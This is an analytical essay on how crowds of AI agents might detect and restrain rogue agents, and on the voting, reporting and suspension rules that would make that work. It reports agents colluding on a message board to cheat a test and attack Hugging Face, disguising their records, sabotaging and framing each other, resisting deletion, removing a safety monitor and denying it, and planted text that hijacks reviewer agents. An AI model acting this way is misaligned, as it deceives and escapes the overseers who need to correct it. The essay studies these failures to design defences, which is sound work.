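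None of the 1,206 agents warned anyone, but this may be only slightly stronger evidence than silence from a handful of agents, because nearly all of them were copies of one model in the same situation. Copies with different instructions might all have stayed silent too, or they might all have spoken up. The silence would be stronger evidence if the agents were independent. In that case, if each had a 1 in 400 chance of warning someone, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no warnings.

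The agents on the board were also an unusual sample. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test probably never saw it, so nobody knows what they would have done. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring systems for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse to help with hacking, and it's unclear how much alignment training the research model had received. The incident is strong evidence that copies of a model may not check each other, but weaker evidence about how a crowd that started out well aligned would behave.

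No agent is known to have helped end the attack. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main organisers, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

OpenAI had interrupted an earlier message board without knowing it was there. On July 4, heavy traffic from agents overloaded the server, which led the company to investigate and replace it two days later, wiping the old messages. On July 8 some agents in the new test set up another board, and about five hours later an agent unaware of that board set up the one that became the main board. Deleting the messages didn't change what led copies of the model to communicate or how quickly they found a way to do it.

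Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' warning that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### When the watchers are copies too

Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search them. Because other copies of that model had taken part in the attack, the investigation was also an informal test of whether a model will report misconduct by its own copies and by other models.

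The reviewers reported a great deal, and the investigators could not have covered so much material in the time without them. But they often took the side of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent-looking description. The reviewer's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

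The investigators didn't catch a reviewer lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They also had no other model for comparison, so the leniency may have come from the reviewers' instructions or from a weakness that many models share. Better instructions improved the results somewhat. Even so, reviewers that treat the group's approval as an excuse are poorly suited to investigating a group that has gone wrong.

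The records were not fully reliable either, because agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The disguises the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents that explained their motives wanted to fool the grader rather than people. But an honest agent needs evidence to accuse a colleague, and a more determined rogue might alter the records the others would rely on.

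Agents from another company have also coordinated when they were supposed to be working separately. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a real attack, pressuring the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Anderson reports that copies of the model also coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories, and used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson considers this coordination less serious than that of the OpenAI agents, but it makes the problem harder to blame on one company's model.

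### How bad behavior spreads

Deepak Akkil, who helped build the simulated town described in the last section, told the magazine Shaastra that an agent that is hugged tends to hug others within an hour, and that crimes spread in the same way. Such spreading might help explain why Kade, the Claude agent in the mixed town, started stealing, although the arson against it explains this more directly.

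A little arithmetic shows why some outbreaks die away and others grow. Let r be the average number of agents that each misbehaving agent leads to misbehave. If r is below 1, one bad agent eventually produces an average total, including itself, of

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If r is 1.5, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of agents to convert. Even a filter that misses half of the harmful messages reduces r to 0.75, and the average outbreak then stops at four agents.

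This fits the most encouraging evidence, from Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and, by Anderson's account, found the risks easy to limit for now. Anderson suspects this may partly be because ideas that would catch on in a swarm are hard to simulate. Researchers have to invent a harmful idea and release it, while the agents at OpenAI came up with their own, suited to a problem many of them faced. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of spread that would be much harder to filter, in which the influence travels through hidden associations instead of anything a reader would recognise as harmful.

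A shared message board also makes r larger, because one post can reach every agent that arrives later. If 1,200 agents read a post and each has a 1% chance of following it, twelve will on average. On OpenAI's server, 53 agents were posting within three hours of the first message on the main board, and 76 within six.

Copies may also all change sides at about the same point. Suppose each agent joins in once a certain share of its peers have done so. In a varied crowd, some agents join early and others hold out. If every agent in a crowd of a hundred has the same threshold of 20%, nobody follows a single rogue, but everyone else joins once there are twenty. Participation in the Hugging Face attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. The agents may not have been imitating each other, though, because one had just shown that the attack worked, which gave all the others the same new reason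 to join.

A shared environment, such as a company's main code repository, could also make every agent in it start misbehaving without any of them influencing another. Anderson thinks AI companies underestimate such sudden changes because they look for evidence of a model that secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere. Agents that behave well in every other setting could still misbehave together in the shared environment.

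Anderson also expects rogue swarms to become more ambitious than their members. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck alone and look for help, and swarms with persistent goals are more likely to survive attempts to remove them. The evidence so far is mixed. The OpenAI agents sought each other out after getting stuck, but they never pursued anything more ambitious than cheating in a test.

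### The September simulations

Emergence AI, the company behind the simulated town, published a second round of experiments in September 2026. According to *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026), the company ran eight simulations and found that agents easily teamed up to get around safety restrictions.

This time the company introduced surprises such as phishing attacks and false information. According to Wallstreetcn's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, the agents then gave in to social pressure and tried to hide what they were doing. When they thought people might end the experiment, they looked into ways to survive deletion.

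In one scenario, agents accepted other agents' false accusations without checking them and voted to "kill" another agent. They acted together on those accusations rather than staying silent or free-riding.

The agents also invented expressions that spread through their groups, without being told to or rewarded for it. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) gives two examples. In one world, "cold hands" came to mean independent reviewers. In another, "the ledger remembers" meant that past actions would count against an agent. Both phrases would suit a community that keeps its members honest. But human observers found the agents' language hard to follow, so a person might not understand an agent's warning or might miss a plot the agents were discussing openly.

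### Agents that refuse

Agents have also resisted in some cases. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents with email, chat accounts, long-term memory and control of their own computers. Four ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to trick or break them. Four of the sixteen cases on the study's timeline are defensive, with agents refusing harmful requests or warning each other.

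These cases show that agents can look out for one another outside a scripted game. We can't infer from them how often this happens, because the researchers looked for striking examples and didn't measure rates. They also saw agents pass unsafe practices on to each other, obey people who had no authority over them and report success on tasks they hadn't completed.

In the first case, a researcher emailed a secret to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and then pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after asking for confirmation, it disabled its own email program. This also cut off its owner's access, and Ash didn't make sure that the secret was gone. Ash was trying to protect someone, but it sided with a stranger and did more damage than the problem justified.

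A good colleague would have asked its owner first. Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level two of Reuth Mirsky's scale, which runs from zero to five. Agents at that level can carry out well-defined tasks by themselves, but only at level three do they recognise when a situation is beyond them and hand it to a human. The agents in the study sometimes passed suspicious emails on to their owners, but they rarely started anything without detailed instructions. Such an agent might well answer truthfully if asked about a rogue colleague, but never raise the matter unprompted.

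The agents that refused were also in an easier position than those on OpenAI's message board. They were mostly turning down people who were openly testing them. The requests on the message board came from other agents that had the same task and the same difficulties, and that offered something useful in return.

### Safe agents, unsafe group

A group of agents may be unsafe even if every agent in it passes its safety tests. An agent is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or switch it off. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group.

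Suppose ten agents keep a website running. Each shuts down as soon as its operator tells it to, but also has the ordinary duty of restarting any other agent that has stopped. If the operator switches off one agent, another restarts it a minute later, so shutting down the whole group means stopping all ten within the same minute. If each command has an independent 95% chance of getting through in time, the shutdown succeeds only about 60% of the time. No agent has disobeyed, and testing any one of them alone would not have revealed the problem.

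Similarly, a project can continue after the agents working on it stop, even if none of them resists being switched off. The agent that started the main message board at OpenAI had little of its budget left when a newcomer arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent passed on its notes, and the newcomer went on to organise hundreds of others.

The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often real groups are built this way. It still means that certifying each agent as correctable isn't enough to conclude that the crowd is correctable.

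Similarly, agents that are each vigilant may still miss a problem as a group. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for a spying campaign. The hackers' system divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate agents. An agent that would have refused to take part in a break-in might agree to list a company's computers, while a second checked a login and a third moved some files. More vigilant agents wouldn't necessarily have helped, since each saw only its own task. Makins and colleagues show that monitoring each agent's record separately fails against this kind of attack.

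Anderson offers two overlapping explanations for why a group of agents may behave worse than its members would alone. Contact with the others may make each agent worse, as seems to have happened on the message board, or the group may behave badly even though none of its members has changed. The teams Shen and colleagues studied, which acted less ethically than single agents, seem to fit the second explanation better, at least in the software tasks, where no agent kept track of the overall ethical goal. Blocking harmful messages could help with the first problem but not the second, because a team can fail to notice what it is doing without any agent sending a harmful message.

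## What harm can agents do when they police each other?

The agents on OpenAI's message board did too little to stop each other, but agents can also attack other agents that are only doing their jobs. This happened in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, after the company had seen similar behavior in real use.

Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same Python software to convert, one to Go, another to Rust and the third to TypeScript. The software ran on a machine that all three could access. Each copy started with no information about the other two. Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes with each model, over four hours each.

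The copies couldn't all succeed, and they got in each other's way. With every model tested, they soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work with increasingly aggressive malware while protecting their own work. Some framed another copy for their sabotage.

Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one copy locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. For the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

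In many of the truces, the copies apologised, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. But the 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was. In some episodes one copy won by force before undoing this and making peace, and a more capable agent can do more damage before it reverses course.

Agents can also agree to a truce without involving people. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to see which programming language made the software perform best. In one, the Rust copy looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then conceded and abandoned their own users' instructions.

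### Three loyal agents

None of the three copies was rogue when it started. Each was faithful to its task and had real evidence against the others, because something kept interfering with its work. Each was wrong only about the reason for the interference. A copy that won by force had noticed a threat, acted on it, and been strong and quick enough to end it, which would have been a successful check if there had been a rogue to stop.

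Acting on the suspicion then made it true. Nobody had asked for sabotage, but once one copy retaliated, the others had a real offender to deal with. A fourth agent arriving an hour later would have found three saboteurs and might not have been able to tell who started it, especially if one had framed another.

Force also failed to settle the disagreement correctly. It left the software with whichever copy was best at locking the others out, regardless of which language people wanted. A person could have settled that question in one sentence.

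Anthropic thinks the older models behaved worst because they repeatedly failed to consider the other copies' goals. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler similarly argues that two agents may cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. An agent may see that another agent has replaced a file, but not who told it to.

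The experiment doesn't show how often agents mistake colleagues for enemies in ordinary work, because its conflicting instructions guaranteed a clash. The agents also had enough control over the shared machine to shut each other out, and as copies of one model they were likely to misread the situation in the same way. Agents that share a goal would have less to fight about, though they could still mistake a colleague's clumsy work for sabotage.

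### Ten innocent agents out of eleven

Better judgment would prevent some of these fights. But when rogues are rare, even very accurate judges mostly accuse the innocent. Suppose one agent in 1,000 is rogue, and the others correctly identify 99% of rogue agents and 99% of innocent ones. Among 100,000 agents, 100 are rogue, and the judges accuse 99 of them. They also accuse 1% of the 99,900 innocent agents, which is 999. About 91% of the 1,098 agents they accuse are innocent.

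More generally, let r be the share of agents that are rogue, s the chance that the judges accuse a rogue, and f the chance that they accuse an innocent agent. Then

P(rogue, given accused) = r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

In the example, only 9% of the accused are guilty. Catching every rogue instead of 99% of them would barely change that share. For half of the accused to be guilty, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. In Anthropic's experiment, r was zero at the start, so the first accusation in every episode had to be false, no matter how good the judge was.

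A second opinion helps a great deal if it is independent. If another judge with the same accuracy reviews all 1,098 accusations, it will uphold about 98 of the 99 correct ones and only 10 of the 999 false ones. About 91% of the agents still accused will then be rogue. But if the second judge is a copy of the first and makes all the same mistakes, it will uphold all 1,098 accusations, and ten in eleven will still be false.

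Larger crowds are more likely to accuse an innocent agent. A hundred lookouts are good at spotting a rogue because only one has to see it. But if any lookout can also disable an agent it suspects, an innocent agent is safe only if all hundred judge it correctly. If each lookout independently has a 1% chance of misjudging an innocent agent, the chance that at least one disables it is 63%. With eleven lookouts, the chance is 10%.

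Mistakes like these also weaken the defense. If the twelve-agent security team wrongly disables a good reviewer, it loses an agent that reads alerts and might catch the bad reviewer. These figures assume that everyone is honest, but colluding agents may slander their rivals, as they did in the giving game.

### Hijacking a guard

A rogue agent or an outside attacker might also take over one of the guards. In the AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (July 2026), Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf showed that attackers could turn popular Anthropic and OpenAI agents against users who had asked them to check untrusted software for security problems. The agents' existing safeguards did not prevent this.

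Policing exposes agents to this danger more than most jobs do. To decide whether a colleague has gone rogue, an agent has to read what the colleague wrote, and a rogue agent can leave instructions in that text for whoever investigates it.

Suppose a company lets each of its twelve reviewers disable any of the others. A hijacked reviewer, which could already close the alerts it received, can now also disable the eleven colleagues that might have caught it. If each reviewer has an independent 1% chance of being hijacked, the chance that an attacker controls at least one is 11% with twelve reviewers and 63% with a hundred. The hijacked agent can also act first, because the honest ones wait for evidence before they disable anyone.

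Giving the power to only one agent would cut the risk to 1%, but no other agent could then stop it if it went wrong. An agent controlled by an attacker is much less dangerous if it can only raise an alarm than if it can shut down other agents, though it can still waste people's time or accuse the wrong agent.

The AI Now Institute goes further and advises against using agents for cyber defense at all. It argues that developers can't fix the weakness within the models, because the models can't tell untrusted data from safe instructions. One successful attack on existing products shows that the danger is real, but doesn't rule out a design that could contain it. Giving up defensive agents would also leave people to face AI attackers with slower tools. The institute's narrower advice is easier to accept. It warns against letting an agent read untrusted material if the agent can also run arbitrary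 code or reach critical systems. That warning would often apply to an agent with the power to disable other agents.

### Act now or ask first?

An agent that suspects a colleague can act at once and risk being wrong, or ask a person and risk being late. Let p be the probability that the colleague is rogue, h the harm a rogue does per hour, w the number of hours a person takes to answer, and c the cost of disabling an innocent agent. If the person always answers correctly, acting alone is better only if

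p × h × w > (1 − p) × c

If p is one in eleven, as in the earlier example, the harm a rogue would do during the wait has to exceed ten times c, the harm done by acting on a mistake. If a person takes six hours to answer, a rogue that does 1.7 times c in harm per hour would justify acting alone. If a person answers in six minutes, the rogue would have to do 100 times c per hour. Quick answers from people therefore remove much of the case for letting agents act alone. Mild, reversible measures such as a brief pause strengthen that case because they reduce c.

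The formula favours acting alone when the possible harm is enormous, even if the suspicion is weak. A rogue about to take over a power grid may leave no time to consult anyone. But this reasoning makes an agent easy to manipulate, because anyone who wants it to attack a colleague only has to invent an emergency.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public guidelines for its models, addresses this kind of pressure. It gives the example of a message claiming that thousands of people will die unless the model does something, and instructs the model not to let such arguments change how it interprets its more authoritative rules.

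OpenAI's October 2025 guidelines bar its models from taking on goals of their own, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and give whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. An agent also has to stay within a scope agreed with its user and ask before going further, even when going further seems to be in the user's best interest. If two of the most basic rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

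OpenAI handles enforcement itself. It automatically monitors for misuse and, after human review, may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety.

These rules don't require an agent to keep quiet about a rogue. A reviewer that finds a wrongly closed alert could presumably tell the company, since catching break-ins is its job. But it couldn't suspend the bad reviewer's account or write to a newspaper without authorisation.

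OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a new section tells models to support correction and shutdown, and to flag any evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight. If that includes misalignment in other agents, a reviewer now has a duty to report a misaligned colleague. Another new passage tells models not to get around a prohibition by delegating, so an agent that may not disable a colleague may not ask another agent to do it.

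Mowshowitz points out that users can now override the instruction to control side effects, which nobody could override before. A user could therefore more easily tell a defensive agent to be less careful about collateral damage.

Microsoft also emphasises human control. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the company's 37-page draft code, which is meant to guide the development of its models from 2027.

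Published guidelines restrain a model only as far as its training gets it to follow them. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow its new guidelines (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before publishing them, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### The case for whistleblowing

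By contrast, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that agents should be able to blow the whistle. They reason that nobody can write rules that cover every kind of bad behavior, so an agent sometimes has to break a rule, such as a duty of secrecy, to serve the purpose behind the rules.

One paper opposes having agents report whatever looks suspicious. It discusses an example from earlier work in which a smart house smells marijuana in a teenager's room and calls the police. The house may be right about the smoke, but it isn't clear that it should report the teenager, and the paper states a personal preference for very strong privacy at home.

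The proposed system gives agents a series of approved channels for reports. A report normally goes first to the company's compliance staff. If they fail to deal with it, it can go to an independent auditor or a regulator. An agent can skip the first step in an urgent case. The system checks whether the agent had proper access to the information and whether reliable evidence, such as logs, contradicts the claim. It then replaces the agent's name with a pseudonym to protect it from retaliation. The access and evidence checks reduce f in the earlier formula before anyone acts on an accusation.

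The system currently covers only reports about the company that built or runs the agent. Slavkovik and colleagues consider whistleblowing on other agents the hardest case to argue for, because it isn't clear how much one agent knows about another's behavior. They add that the law hasn't settled who is liable when a machine wrongly reports someone.

Neither side proposes that agents should disable each other whenever they see fit, and both would let an agent report a problem to someone inside the company. They differ most when the company is part of the problem. Suppose the company knows that the twelfth reviewer closes real alerts, but keeps that reviewer because it makes the team look efficient. If another reviewer warned the company and was ignored, OpenAI's 2025 rules would not let it go to a regulator on its own initiative, but a version of the ladder extended to cover other agents would.

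Whoever receives the reports has to read them properly. The AI Now Institute doubts that human approval is much protection, because people who are short of time and get many requests tend to trust the machine and stop checking. OpenAI also warned in 2025 that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything.

False accusations would make this worse. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 1,098 accusations in the earlier example would need 183 hours, would find about ten out of eleven false, and would be tempted to dismiss them all. If an independent second judge screened the accusations first, 108 would remain, and reviewing them would take 18 hours.

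## What rules and powers would make the crowd an effective check?

An honest agent that suspects a colleague has to reach agreement with the others, while the colleague may be telling each of them something different. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) solves a version of this and shows how many members a group needs for the honest ones to agree despite a given number of traitors.

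### Three generals fail, four succeed

A commander and two lieutenants, Ana and Ben, surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. One of the three is a traitor. The commander orders an attack or a retreat. Loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order.

Suppose the commander tells Ana to attack, but Ben reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either Ben is lying about a loyal commander, or a treacherous commander gave them different orders. Ana can't tell which, and she must attack if Ben is lying, so she has to attack whenever the commander tells her to. By the same reasoning, a loyal Ben has to retreat when the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore always make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

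Adding a third lieutenant, Cem, solves the problem. Each lieutenant repeats the order to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions. If only Ben lies, Ana and Cem each have two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and tells Ana and Ben to attack and Cem to retreat, all three lieutenants get the same three versions, so they all attack.

In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to cope with f traitors. Nine generals, for example, cannot cope with three traitors. If they could, three generals could cope with one traitor by each playing the parts of three of the nine, and that is impossible. The twelve alert reviewers could cope with three traitors, which takes ten members, but not four, which takes thirteen.

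To hold a vote this way, each reviewer takes a turn as commander and sends out its own verdict. The honest reviewers then all have the same list of twelve verdicts and adopt the majority verdict. Sharing one verdict among twelve reviewers takes up to about 110 messages to guard against one traitor and up to about 7,900 to guard against three.

Digital signatures remove the limit on traitors. If the commander signs each order, Ben can't invent one, and a commander who signs two different orders gives Ana and Ben proof of treachery. A company that collects all the votes on its own server doesn't need the procedure, because the rogue can't give different votes to different colleagues. The theorem matters most where the agents have nobody they all trust to count the votes, such as on the open internet.

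A protocol like this partly restores two of the five conditions. A rogue can no longer discredit a warning by telling each agent a different story, and the agents willing to act will all act on the same decision.

### What agreement doesn't provide

The theorem assumes a fixed list of members. Eleven honest reviewers can cope with up to five traitors, because five is less than a third of the resulting group of sixteen. A lone rogue that registers five extra accounts counts as six traitors, which is more than a third of seventeen, so the guarantee no longer holds.

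The guarantee also depends on having no more than f traitors, and designers usually choose f by assuming that members fail independently. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of hijacking each of twelve reviewers, the chance of hijacking more than three is only about 1 in 200,000. That chance rises to 1 in 100 if the reviewers are copies that all fall for the same planted message, because the attacker then hijacks either all twelve or none.

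Honest members must also follow the procedure exactly, which ordinary software does far more reliably than a language model.

Even a perfect protocol doesn't guarantee that the group is right. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a sensor gives a meaningless reading, the protocol can only make every computer use the same meaningless reading. Traitors can also tip a vote when the loyal members are almost evenly split. Lamport and colleagues accept this because neither choice could then be called bad. That reasoning doesn't suit security alerts, since honest reviewers may be evenly split over a real break-in. Even a unanimous verdict against a rogue agent won't stop it unless someone can carry the verdict out.

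### When the generals are language models

Language models often fail to agree even when none of them is a traitor. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number, but only 41.6% of the groups settled on one that a member had started with. Groups of 4 succeeded 47% of the time and groups of 16 succeeded 33% of the time. The researchers tested two models, and telling the better one that traitors might be present cut its success rate from 75% to 59%, even though there were none.

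Adding a single attacker to eight honest agents made agreement much rarer. Attackers mostly kept groups from settling on any number, and seldom got them to settle on an invalid one. That delay would suit a rogue agent that only needs time.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) found that filtering out extreme proposals can restore agreement. They gave a similar task to fifteen honest agents running a small Llama model. With six attackers, which is within the theorem's limit for a group of 21, the honest agents did not agree in any of the thirty trials. The researchers then used ordinary code to remove the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw the rest, cutting as many from each end as there were attackers. With this filter, nearly every group agreed. It still worked when it removed six proposals from each end and there were four or fewer attackers,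 so an operator needs only an upper limit on the number of attackers.

The attackers were easy to filter out because they always pushed towards extreme numbers. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker proposing moderate numbers could get past the filter. Still, the result suggests that models should judge the evidence while ordinary software collects and counts their votes.

An insider did less damage to a small group of more capable agents. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) put one insider among three honest GPT-4o agents, so the group had the four members that the theorem requires. The honest agents had ten rounds to gather at the same point on a line. They succeeded 95% of the time without an insider, 86% with one told to obstruct them, and 83% with one trained on a simulation of how they would respond. The difference between the two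 insiders' results is small enough to be chance. Groups with one mix of personalities agreed more often with an insider than without one.

A rogue can also mislead with arguments, which are harder to sort and trim than numbers. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers that read each other's messages and decided whether to back an ally's argument or try a new one. On general-knowledge questions, groups running GPT-5-Nano answered correctly 54% of the time when the attackers worked separately and 39% when they cooperated.

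One defense uses another language model to check every sentence. The model corrects the errors it finds, adds up its confidence in each one for each agent, and excludes agents with high totals from the final vote. This raised the groups' success rate against cooperating attackers from 39% to 80%. On logic puzzles, it raised the rate from 6.5% to 41%, but an older method that isolates suspicious agents did better, at 52%.

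Some of that improvement may come from consulting another well-informed model rather than from catching liars. The checker also needs to know the truth independently. It can correct a false statement about chemistry, but it can't tell whether a colleague's owner approved a file transfer unless it can see the approval. A checker with access to such records would help the other agents decide which warnings to believe.

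### A second route for the same information

A faulty agent does more damage when its teammates have no other source for what it provides. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested teams running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o with one faulty agent in each. Performance fell by 23.7% in teams that passed work down a chain, 10.5% in flat teams whose members all talked to each other, and 5.5% in hierarchies. The paper attributes the hierarchies' smaller loss to the senior agent, which compares several versions of the same answer. Letting agents challenge each other and adding an inspector recovered up to 96% of the loss in the weaker teams.

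However, the faulty agent in the hierarchies was always a worker, never the judge. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) tested a liar at the centre in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*. Four agents each chose whether to cooperate. An agent that cooperated earned 10 if all four did and nothing otherwise, while an agent that didn't cooperate always earned 3. One agent always promised to cooperate and never did. When everyone could see everyone's messages, the other three still cooperated half the time. When all messages went through one central agent, they cooperated 28% of the time if that agent was honest and 13% if it was the liar.

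A single rogue agent can block any defense that requires every agent to cooperate. The group as a whole never succeeded, because the rules required all four agents to cooperate. The honest agents noticed the betrayal within a round but could not continue without the liar.

Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, notes that groups with a rotating leader stall if several leaders in a row are malicious. Jo proposes having some agents produce answers in parallel while others score them independently.

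Flat teams also did better than hierarchies in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which tested communication faults. The advantage was large only when another branch of the team already had the missing information, and was below 0.7% otherwise. This fits the explanation for the hierarchies' success in the older study, because a judge that compares several answers also has more than one source. Designers should therefore focus less on the shape of the team than on whether each important fact reaches the decision by two routes.

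An operator can also watch the most important channels between agents more closely. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, found that a fifth of the channels accounted for more than half of successful attacks. They ranked channels by their position in the team and by how much the team's work suffered without them, without first observing any attacks. In a customer-service team, the top tenth of channels covered 34% of successful attacks, compared with 16% for a random tenth. Focusing on the top-ranked channels reduces the monitoring needed to notice attacks, although an attacker could still use the channels that nobody watches.

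No structure is safest against every threat. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen designs against a malicious user rather than a rogue member. In a web browser, GPT-4o completed 10% of harmful tasks when it worked alone, 31% when a coordinator split the work among four specialists, and 3% when a coordinator supervised a single worker step by step. But in programming, step-by-step supervision raised the completion rate for harmful tasks from 9% to 25%, so an operator has to test the team it plans to use on the work that team will do.

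### What farmers and fishers worked out

A crowd of agents has to keep order for years, which takes more than a good procedure for voting on a single case. Some human communities have done this for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared groups that shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals to find what the lasting ones had in common.

It was clear who belonged to the group. The rules suited local conditions, most members could help to change them, and governments let the members organise themselves. The people who monitored the resource were members or answered to them. Rule-breakers usually received a small penalty at first and a larger one for repeated or serious offences. Members could settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Large systems had these arrangements in layers, from the local canal to the whole river.

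Monitoring was often a by-product of ordinary work. Where farmers took turns drawing water from a canal, the next farmer was already waiting and had good reason to notice if the one before took too long. Watching took almost no extra effort and benefited the watcher directly, so the farmers largely avoided the problem of each leaving it to the others. A company could copy this by having each reviewer start its shift by rechecking the alerts the previous reviewer closed, and rewarding it for the mistakes it finds.

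Agents lack most of what makes such rules work. They have no reputation at stake, nowhere to appeal and, as Anthropic puts it, "no colleague who remembers them". People can also copy or repurpose an agent at any time. Four of Ostrom's conditions suggest what designers would have to build.

| In lasting communities | For agents | Which conditions it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | A lasting identity tied to a known owner | The others believe a true warning |
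| Monitoring | A record of conduct that agents can't alter | Someone notices; the others believe it |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A reporting channel that someone reads | The others believe it; they act in time |
| Graduated sanctions | Powers to pause and suspend, with more consents for harsher steps | Enough of them act; they are strong enough |

An identity is useful only if it's hard to replace. Suspending an agent achieves little if its owner can start a fresh copy a minute later. Reputation should attach to the owner as well as the agent, perhaps with a deposit that the owner loses if the agent does harm. Even a lasting identity doesn't prove that an agent is still trustworthy. As Li and colleagues point out, authentication can confirm who sent a message but not whether an attacker has compromised the sender or whether the message is true.

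A record of the agents' actions gives an honest accuser evidence that the other agents can check themselves. The company has to store these records where the agents can't alter them, because some of OpenAI's agents disguised what they had done.

A good reporting channel also makes agents more likely to report. In the volunteer's dilemma with ten agents, reducing the burden of reporting from a fifth of the benefit to a hundredth lowers the chance that nobody reports from 17% to 0.6%.

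Someone still has to read the reports. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI moderators handle routine matters and people handle ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases. An accusation that an agent has gone rogue should count as exceptional. The reporting channel could pass it to another person if nobody replies within, say, ten minutes.

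### How many agents should it take to suspend one?

Requiring several agents to agree before acting against another protects innocent agents from a single mistaken or hijacked colleague, but requiring too many makes a real rogue harder to stop. Suppose eleven agents review a twelfth. Each has an independent 1% chance of mistaking an innocent agent for a rogue and a 50% chance of recognising a real one.

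| Consents needed | Chance of suspending an innocent agent | Chance of suspending a rogue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 97% |
| 6 | Almost zero | 50% |
| 11 | Almost zero | 0.05% |

Requiring three agents to consent to a suspension, instead of one, prevents nearly all false suspensions and lets few rogues escape. The benefit depends on the agents judging independently, since copies that make the same mistake would all consent to the same false suspension.

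The number of votes needed to suspend an agent should also be larger than the number of possible rogues among the voters, so that they can't suspend anyone by themselves, and no larger than the number of honest voters, so that the rogues can't block a suspension. With eleven voters, of whom up to three may be rogue, any number from four to eight meets both requirements. The accused agent shouldn't vote. In the simulated town, the residents needed Mira's own vote to remove Mira.

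Collecting consents takes time, so milder steps should need fewer. For example, any one reviewer could pause a colleague for ten minutes, four together could suspend it for a day, and only a person could remove it permanently. These rules would help agents act in time and limit the damage from false accusations. A hijacked reviewer could abuse the pause by stopping one colleague after another, but the software could allow each reviewer only one pause until a person has checked that pause.

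Removing the rogue agent may not undo everything it did. The alert reviewers recovered once the attackers were gone, but some other crowds kept the attackers' opinion.

These powers work only if the agents' decision has a direct effect. Within a company, the operator can connect the vote to the system that controls accounts, so the reviewers don't have to enforce it themselves. Between companies, even a well-organised crowd can only complain unless a cloud provider has agreed in advance to freeze an account when a certain number of recognised agents present evidence against it.

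### A standing coalition of defensive AIs

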